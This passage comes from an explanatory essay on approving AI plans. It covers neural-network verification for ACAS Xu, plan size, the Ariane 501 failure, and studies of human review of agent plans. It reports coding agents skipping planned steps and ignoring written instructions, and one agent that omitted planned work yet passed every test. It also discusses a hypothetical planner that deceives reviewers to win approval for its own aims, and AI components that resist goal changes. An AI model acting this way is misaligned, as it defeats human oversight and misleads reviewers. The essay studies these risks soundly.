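Some of this disagreement may come from changes to ACAS Xu rather than poor copying, because the networks almost certainly learned from a different version of the table. Julian and colleagues describe a table with 120 million states, while the five tables in the 2026 comparison have about 449 million. The newer tables use ten values for the time until vertical separation is lost, and the networks use nine. Boniol and colleagues also cite a technical standard from December 2020, several years after Julian's team trained its networks. Neither paper discusses the mismatch. *A Robust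 Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the original training data are unavailable, so outsiders can't easily separate the two causes.

Another possible cause is an omitted penalty. Julian and colleagues removed one penalty from the training data because its sudden jumps were hard for a network to learn, and added it back to the scores afterwards. A comparison that doesn't add it back will find too many "clear of conflict" advisories. But the penalty applies only when the previous advisory was a turn, so it can't explain the lowest figure, 57 percent, which is for a network trained for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict".

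The best evidence on how accurately a network copies the table comes from Julian and colleagues' own test, which compared one large network with the table it had learned from. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02 percent of states, or about 2.4 million. In states where the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 90 to 94 percent of the time. The network was therefore less accurate in those states than in the rest, even if the 2026 comparison exaggerates the gap. Because most states need no turn, a network can agree with the table in almost all states and still make most of its mistakes where a turn matters.

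A different advisory may still be safe. In many states the two best advisories have nearly equal scores, and the simulations showed no overall loss of safety. Engineers who want exact agreement can add a "safety net". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which the network handles the states it gets right and a small lookup table handles the rest. Building one requires a correct answer for every state, which ACAS Xu has and most learned policies don't.

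### An exact table that a computer can check

Boniol and colleagues shrank the tables without a network by storing each one as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches merge. For the delivery robot, a diagram that began with "Is the alarm sounding?" would need only one branch for all 16 alarm states, because the plan is to stop and call in every one of them.

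An ACAS Xu state takes 30 binary digits to describe. A diagram's size depends heavily on the order in which it tests them, and for one table a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. As working programs, the five diagrams together take up about 12 megabytes, several times as much as the networks but only a tenth of the 120 megabytes that Julian and colleagues had considered small enough for older aircraft hardware. The researchers checked the programs against every entry in the tables and found no differences. The diagrams leave out the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to combine advisories for several intruders, so they work only for one intruder at a time.

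To check a property, a computer combines three conditions: the property covers the state, the table gives a certain advisory there, and the property forbids that advisory. If no state satisfies all three, the property holds throughout the table. Otherwise, the computer can produce a state that violates it. This method is as exact as Reluplex, and it is much simpler because the diagram contains no weighted sums.

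Using this method, Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten Reluplex properties fail on at least one table. They present this as a conflict between the tables and what Katz and colleagues had proved about the networks. Most of the conflict disappears on a closer look:

- The rule that a near intruder from the left calls for a strong right turn fails only after a previous right turn. Katz and colleagues had tested it only after "clear of conflict", where the table obeys it too.
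- The rule against strong turns at large vertical separations fails only after a weak turn. The original again concerned "clear of conflict", and Reluplex had run out of time on it anyway.
- The rule that "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice for a distant intruder had already failed on 35 networks.
- The remaining failure concerns a limit on the score for "clear of conflict". The diagrams contain no scores, so this check must have used some restated version of the property.

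The straight-ahead property holds in all five tables. The rule about advisories after a weak left also holds in the one table it applies to, but Reluplex found a network that violated it. One would expect this sort of error from imperfect copying.

The exercise is still useful for anyone who has to approve a plan. The table was explicit and complete, and it served as the reference for the whole system, but a mechanical check found advisories in it that contradicted experts' written descriptions of sensible behavior.

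### How large a network can be

For a network like those in ACAS Xu, a reviewer who has the parameters and a precise property to check can sometimes get a definite answer about millions of states that no aircraft has ever been in. This weakens the second premise of the argument for plans, that a learned policy's unobserved actions are written nowhere a reviewer can read. They are still not written down, but a computer can work some of them out. The remaining question is how far this extends to networks with more than 13,000 parameters.

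Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to be fast for every network. Most current tools save time by calculating limits on each layer's values instead of exact values. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of how these limits can be too wide. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. A tool that treats a + b and a − b as unrelated will calculate that their sum lies between −4 and 4. But the sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. In a deep network, such overestimates can build up until the limits are too wide to prove anything, and the tool must either split the problem into cases or stop without an answer.

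Memory is another obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the calculation over two graphics processors and completed a proof for ResNet-large, a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. They also calculated limits for a network with a single layer of about 1.07 billion weights, but that was a test of memory use, with no safety property to prove.

Researchers try to verify fairly large networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 25 sets of test problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 problems include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A network's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that much has been proved about it, and Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

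How large a network can be verified depends as much on the region of inputs the property covers as on the network itself. For image classifiers, tools most often check that small changes to one particular photograph don't change its label. A proof of that covers an enormous number of images, but they are all nearly identical. When the property covered every possible encounter, Reluplex ran out of time on a network thousands of times smaller than VGG-16.

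Language models add a difficulty that faster computers won't remove. "The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" defines an exact set of inputs, but nobody knows how to define "the user is being manipulated" or "this file contains somebody's private data" as limits on the numbers that enter a network. Even if a tool could handle a model with a trillion parameters, someone would still have to specify which conversations to check and which replies to forbid.

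### Reading a large model's internals

Researchers might avoid this problem by understanding the model instead of proving things about it. Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce its outputs. If it succeeded completely, a reviewer could learn what a model would do in a new state without testing it in that state.

This is already possible for simple networks. If the delivery robot's network has a single layer, an engineer can read the alarm's weights and calculate what the robot will do in all 16 alarm states.

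Most work on large models instead examines the model's internal activity while it processes a particular text. This can reveal things that the output doesn't, such as whether the model is treating its situation as a test. But the activity exists only for texts the model has processed. A record of internal activity from 10,000 conversations contains more information than a record of the replies, but it covers the same conversations. To draw conclusions about other conversations, a reviewer still has to assume that the model will work in a similar way there. That assumption may be safer when it rests on a mechanism that researchers have identified than when it rests on replies alone.

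To work out in advance what a large model would do in states it never visited, a reviewer would need a general account of how its parameters produce its actions. Once the model is in use, a monitor that reads its internal activity might detect a problem in an untested state before the model acts, so that a person or program could step in. That would be valuable for the hospital, which cares more about stopping the robot in a fire than about having predicted its mistake. But it does little to help someone decide today whether to approve the model, unless the approval also covers the monitor and the response to its alarms.

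## What reading every branch of a plan establishes

A reviewer who reads the delivery robot's written plan learns what it prescribes in every state, including those the 200 runs never visited. Line 1 requires the robot to stop and call when the fire alarm sounds, and line 4, the default branch, applies when no other line does.

Reading every branch of a plan gives exact but conditional knowledge. The robot will stop in a fire if it detects the alarm and its controller executes that line of the plan. People will be safe if the stopped robot also does no harm where it stands. The plan can't guarantee any of these conditions, however carefully someone reads it. Reading can also fail simply because the plan has too many branches for anyone to get through.

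### Thirty observations, a billion branches

If a plan makes a series of yes-or-no observations and everything after each one depends on the answer, k observations give 2ᵏ branches. Thirty observations give 1,073,741,824 branches. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each, day and night, would need about 340 years to read them all.

Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, describe such a plan as a tree, with actions at its nodes and observations along its edges. They consider it impossible to generate the complete tree in advance, let alone read it, for even moderately complex problems. Planning researchers have found several ways to make plans smaller, each with its own drawback for the reviewer.

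In the notation of *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I* (2013), a plan can test a condition, follow one of two short branches, and then rejoin at the same next step. If the branches rejoin after each of the 30 observations, the plan has only 60 branches, which take ten minutes to read, but about a billion routes through them. A reviewer who approves each branch separately could miss that one near the start drains the battery needed for another near the end.

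One line can also cover many states, as line 1 does for a fire alarm. Automated planners do this with partial states, which leave irrelevant conditions undefined, as *PRP Rebooted* (2023) explains. In *Computing Contingent Plans via Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning*, Muise, Belle and McIlraith (2014) generated plans that were, in some domains, orders of magnitude smaller than earlier methods could produce. They were responding to the claim that complete plans are often too large to generate.

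These planners save more space by leaving out states the plan can never reach. That is safe only if the planner's model of the world is right. If the engineers forgot to include in the model that an alarm can start, the planner will treat every alarm state as unreachable and can produce a plan that is complete according to that model but has no alarm branch.

*Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations* (2014) argues that some large plans probably have no short form that a machine can still use efficiently. A short plan can also be harder to follow. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (2013) proves, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that plans can be much shorter if they branch on what the agent knows, as in "if you know that the corridor is clear". To tell which branch applies, the reader must work out what the agent could infer from all its observations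 so far.

Engineers can instead limit the number of branches. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, wanted daily plans for a Mars rover that scientists and operations staff could understand and modify, and that engineers had time to simulate in detail. Their algorithm finds the best plan with at most k branch points. In one version, all the branch points lie on a single main line, and the side branches never branch again. A plan with thirty yes-or-no observations then has 31 routes, which a person could read in about five minutes. The rover may do worse in a situation that has no branch. But the algorithm finds the best plan with no branches, then with one, and so on, so engineers can see how much each extra branch improves the plan.

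Another approach is to write the plan in stages. Brafman and Shani's planner picks one of the possible initial states, plans as if that state were the real one, and acts until an observation contradicts that assumption, then plans again. Reviewers could use similar checkpoints. If the 30 observations fall into six stages of five, each stage has 32 branches, and a reviewer reads 192 branches in 32 minutes. But a reviewer has to be available six times and, at the first checkpoint, can't read the sixth stage because nobody has written it yet. Not being able to read later stages is a serious problem if an early action can't be undone.

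Many language-model agents choose one action at a time, which leaves a reviewer little to approve in advance. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) also describes agents that write a full plan before using any tool and replan if a step fails. A reviewer can read the original plan, but approving it doesn't cover a new plan unless the agent submits that one for review too.

When a plan is too long for a person to read, a computer can check whether stated properties hold throughout it, as Boniol and colleagues did with the ACAS Xu tables.

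Default branches save the most space, since one line can cover a billion cases, but the reader learns the least about those cases from them. "In every other case, stop and call" is a sensible instruction for a slow robot in a wide corridor. It would be a bad one for a car in the fast lane, and it has already proved to be a bad one for a rocket.

### Recognizing the case and predicting the effect

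A plan depends on outside functions to execute it. *Planning for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019) formally defines two. One carries out each action, and the other, called a determiner, decides which of the possible outcomes has occurred. The paper treats both as black boxes, so a reviewer can read the entire plan without learning how either works.

For the robot's alarm branch, the determiner may be little more than a wire from the alarm panel. For "the corridor is clear", it could be a camera and a neural network trained on pictures of corridors. The network's outputs on new pictures are implicit branches. If it classifies a picture of a patient in a white gown against a white wall as an empty corridor, the robot will follow line 2 correctly and drive into the patient.

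Recognition errors accumulate in a long plan. If each of 30 observations is correct 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the robot stays on the right branch for the whole plan in only 74 percent of runs.

Even so, this gap is smaller than the one the plan replaced. The network only classifies whether a corridor is clear or occupied, so a tester can label 10,000 pictures and count its mistakes. Engineers can also use the plan to see which mistakes are dangerous. Classifying a clear corridor as occupied delays lunch, but classifying an occupied corridor as clear can injure someone, so the engineers can set the network to output "occupied" whenever the classification is uncertain.

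The robot can also recognize the case correctly and take an action that doesn't have the expected effect. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners who use coding agents, AI systems that write and change software. One described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. A network restriction blocked the connection, but the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's documentation. Another practitioner said that some constraints exist only in someone's head. A reviewer who doesn't know about these constraints can understand every step of a plan and not realize that it will fail.

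Felder and colleagues built a planning tool, Waypoint, that asks the agent to list its assumptions and the evidence for each. If the agent has no evidence from the existing code, it must link the assumption to a later test or state what happens if the assumption is false. The agent must also list what it could not inspect, and it rereads its draft for assumptions it failed to state. This gives reviewers much better questions, but the list will still omit any assumption the agent never notices.

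### When a learned policy carries out the plan

A plan for a more capable robot might include the step "clear the corridor". A learned policy could carry out that step, deciding whom to approach, what to say and whether to push a trolley aside. The reviewer would have approved the instruction, but the evidence about how the policy carries it out would still cover only the states the policy had visited. Drexler's proposal to have separate agents carry out an approved plan in small steps limits what each agent can do, but the reviewer still wouldn't know how an agent will behave within its step.

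A language model can depart from any part of its plan. A coding agent's plan is usually more text in its context, whereas a behavior tree is part of the robot's program, so the controller can't skip a line. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls plans like the coding agent's "advisory" because nothing enforces them.

They examined 21,120 runs in which agents based on four language models tried to fix software bugs. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and then validate the patch. To measure compliance, they multiplied three fractions and took the cube root:

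compliance = (phases included × phases in order × fidelity to the plan)^(1/3)

Fidelity falls when the agent adds kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops includes two of the four phases, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Devstral-small went through the planned phases in order but added other work. When the researchers changed the plan to put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small often still wrote the test first. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and helped the agents fix more bugs, but a poor plan was worse than having no plan.

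Some of these departures were sensible, and newer models may follow plans more reliably. But a reviewer who approved the text would not have known which steps the agent would skip.

Agents in everyday use also ignore instructions. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 written instructions in public software projects with the changes that coding agents actually made, and found average compliance of 59.8 percent. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never, so a short trial should reveal many of the instructions an agent ignores.

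Felder and colleagues followed approved plans through to the finished software. Sixteen developers each reviewed two plans, one in Waypoint and one in a coding agent's ordinary planning mode, and agents then carried out all 32 without supervision. The developers had added 51 requirements whose outcome the researchers could check, and the agents met 42 of them. They met 31 of 33 in the Waypoint plans, which attach checks to each phase, and 11 of 18 in the ordinary plans. The two sets contained different kinds of requirements, so the comparison is only suggestive. One agent left out all the planned web and mobile work, and its software still passed every test the researchers had written for the task.

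Supervising each action can help when the plan is right and the execution is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used a simulated assistant for everyday tasks, including arranging a trip to Japan. The assistant's plan for the trip was correct, but it usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It completed that task correctly 6 percent of the time without human involvement, and 23 percent of the time when users could check and change each action but not the plan.

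### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its navigation software was explicit code with no learned parts, and nearly the same software had flown successfully on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), reconstructed what happened:

1. Two identical navigation units, one active and one in reserve, measured the rocket's orientation and movement.
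2. A routine that aligned the units before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it allowed a quick restart after a late hold in the countdown, and crews had used it once, in 1989. On Ariane 5 it had no purpose.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. A number related to that speed exceeded a limit in the software, and the attempt to convert it to an integer caused an error.
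4. The software did what its specification required after any such error. It reported the failure, saved a record and shut down the processor. The reserve unit failed first, and the active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.
5. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

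The shutdown rule was a default branch, and the units executed it exactly. Its designers intended it for random hardware faults, where switching to a reserve unit makes sense. A design error affects both units, so the rule shut down two healthy computers. The main computer then made a recognition error by reading diagnostic data as flight data.

Engineers had examined the conversion that failed. They identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable whose conversion failed, that reasoning was correct on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5.

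The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the navigation unit's requirements, and the Board found nothing in the code to explain why the variables were unprotected. It concluded that the assumption, "although agreed, was essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". A reviewer might have found the problem with both the code and the new trajectory, but not with the code alone, because it didn't specify how fast the rocket would fly.

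Ariane 4's successful flights were no better as evidence because, like the robot's 200 deliveries, they covered only states in which the dangerous condition never arose. The Board found that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight signals would have exposed the fault, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. In this case, such a test would have been more useful than another review of the code.

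Explicit software did help the investigators, who matched the code to memory recovered from the wreckage and reported about five weeks after starting work. They recommended that engineers state every restriction on a component's use and give the documents that justify a design the same attention as the code. They also wanted reviewers to judge the substance of an argument instead of checking that someone had done a verification.

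### How well people review plans

The Ariane reviewers were specialists, and according to the Board, reviews in a program of that size resolve thousands of problems. People who approve AI agents' plans often have less expertise and less time.

Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw six plans, three correct and three flawed. Half the participants could not edit the plans. On average across the published figures for that half, they trusted the flawed plans as often as the correct ones, 87 percent of the time.

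Some of this trust was reasonable, since the assistant could sometimes succeed with a flawed plan. Working alone, it completed a credit-card payment correctly 78 percent of the time. A currency task is a fairer test of the reviewers. It required two exchanges, but the plan put both in one step, and the assistant could take only one action per step. The tutorial had explained the rules for writing steps. The assistant failed every time it used this plan, yet between 80 and 89 percent of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it.

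Editing raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 percent, but it lowered the average quality of all three plans that were already correct. For one of these, which set an alarm clock, success without supervision fell from 95 to 75 percent. The participants were online workers who received a bonus of five pence for each good plan, and the assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. A hospital safety committee would probably do better, though a newer model's mistakes might be harder to notice.

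Professionals also take shortcuts. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them routinely. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the changes or expected to inspect the result. One said they had learned from repeated requests for confirmation to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reports that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. This is one reason the company lets them approve a whole plan at once, which means they make fewer decisions that each cover more.

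A better format can direct reviewers' attention. In the 16-person trial, developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence with Waypoint and six with ordinary planning. Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. The developers were more willing to let an agent carry out the Waypoint plans, but they did not score significantly better on a short comprehension quiz.

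*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar pattern when people checked what an agent had already done. A display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. Reviewers' confidence is therefore a poor measure of how well a review process works.

Seeing the steps helps reviewers catch some errors. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read a list of existing reviews but failed to use it to filter out old entries before updating a spreadsheet. This was hard to detect from the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the agent's workflow showed the missing link between the two steps. The agent also mistook a fictional place for a real location in Europe. However clear the diagram is, a reviewer has to know or look up the place to catch that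 error.

An organization could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting some in plans, much as testers can try a search method on policies with known weaknesses. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used plausible planted errors, such as leaving out an essential step. Suppose reviewers catch 30 percent of serious errors and never reject a sound plan. If a plan has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious error, their approval lowers that chance only to 41 percent.

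### Whether the hard problem moves into the planner

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares raised a more fundamental objection to Drexler's earlier proposal to divide AI work among separate services. He expected that either the services would lack the kind of intelligence that matters, or one of them would have enough of it to pose the whole alignment problem.

In a system that separates planning from action, that service would probably be the planner. To design a new drug, it may have to discover things its reviewers don't know. If its aims differ from theirs, it can search for plans that serve its own aims and still win approval. The flaws in the everyday plans above were accidental, and people mostly trusted those plans anyway. A planner that searched for its reviewers' weaknesses would be a much harder test for them, much as the Go adversary was for KataGo when it learned to steer KataGo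 into positions that KataGo misjudged.

A defender of a related design accepted that one part would need to be very capable. People would direct that part with a formal specification, and a computer would check its work against the specification. The defender presented the design as a compromise for when time is short and theory is incomplete, not as a system humanity could safely defer to forever. The design also needs a formal model of the relevant science, which the defender thought people would struggle to build without help.

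This works well when people can write the specification. Even for ACAS Xu, researchers specified a property they turned out not to need. A specification for a new drug would have to rule out harms that nobody has thought to list, so part of the hard problem would move from the planner to the specification.

Another reply was that the individual systems don't have to be weak, because even very capable ones would find it difficult to collude under conditions that people could easily create. Critics could therefore expose a dishonest planner. That seems plausible when one system is deceptive, but critics help less with a mistake they share with the planner, like the one Ariane's two identical navigation units shared.

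Another critic worried that a collection of well-behaved AI components might still do harm and resist changes to its goals, as corporations made up of decent people can. To find such a problem, reviewers would have to examine how the components affect one another as well as what each one proposes.

### Approving limits for open-ended tasks

Formal checking works best when the rules and the test of success are already settled, as in Go. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls this a closed world. A request such as "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting" is open, because it doesn't specify an acceptable fare, which travel policy is current or who can approve an exception. An agent can't settle these questions by searching longer for flights.

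Armesto and Kolb propose "intent compilation", which turns such a request into written terms before the agent acts. The terms specify what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, what methods it may follow and who has authority. Actions that satisfy all four form a "delegation envelope". The agent may act alone inside the envelope and must ask at its boundary. Outside it, the agent must refer the matter to someone or do nothing. In their travel example, the agent may put a temporary hold on a domestic fare in the same cabin if the price rises by no more than 200. It needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

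This approach reduces the reading problem, since the reviewer approves limits on actions instead of a branch for every possible set of flights. It doesn't remove the recognition problem. Where it is uncertain whether an action satisfies the terms, Armesto and Kolb would permit it only if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R)

The required probability α(R) never falls as the severity of the action, R, rises. If each of the four conditions independently has a 97 percent chance of holding, the probability that all of them hold is about 89 percent. That might be enough for drafting an email but not for making a payment. These probabilities still have to be estimated, and the estimator may well be a learned model.

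Actions that are permitted individually can also be forbidden in combination. A company may allow an employee to draft payments and to approve payments, but not to do both for the same payment. The written terms therefore also need rules about sequences of actions.

The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb report no new experiments. Both are executives at a company that develops related systems, and they mention those systems only as illustrations. They acknowledge that an institution's rules can authorize harmful actions, that some norms are hard to write down, and that too many terms could make a system unusable or shift work to reviewers. They suggest an experiment that would compare agents that have written terms with agents that only get more time to reason, and count unauthorized actions.

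The default of asking a person is also less reliable when a language model has to apply it. Anthropic says that its agents often meet situations their plans didn't cover and must judge which ones they can resolve themselves. It trains its Claude models to pause in ambiguous situations and reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This is encouraging, but it is behavioral evidence about a learned policy, so it covers only the situations in which Claude was observed. The delivery robot's controller applies line 4 whenever the first three lines don't match, whereas Claude has to decide whether it is uncertain enough to ask. A payment account with a fixed spending limit would enforce that part of the plan whether or not the model asked.
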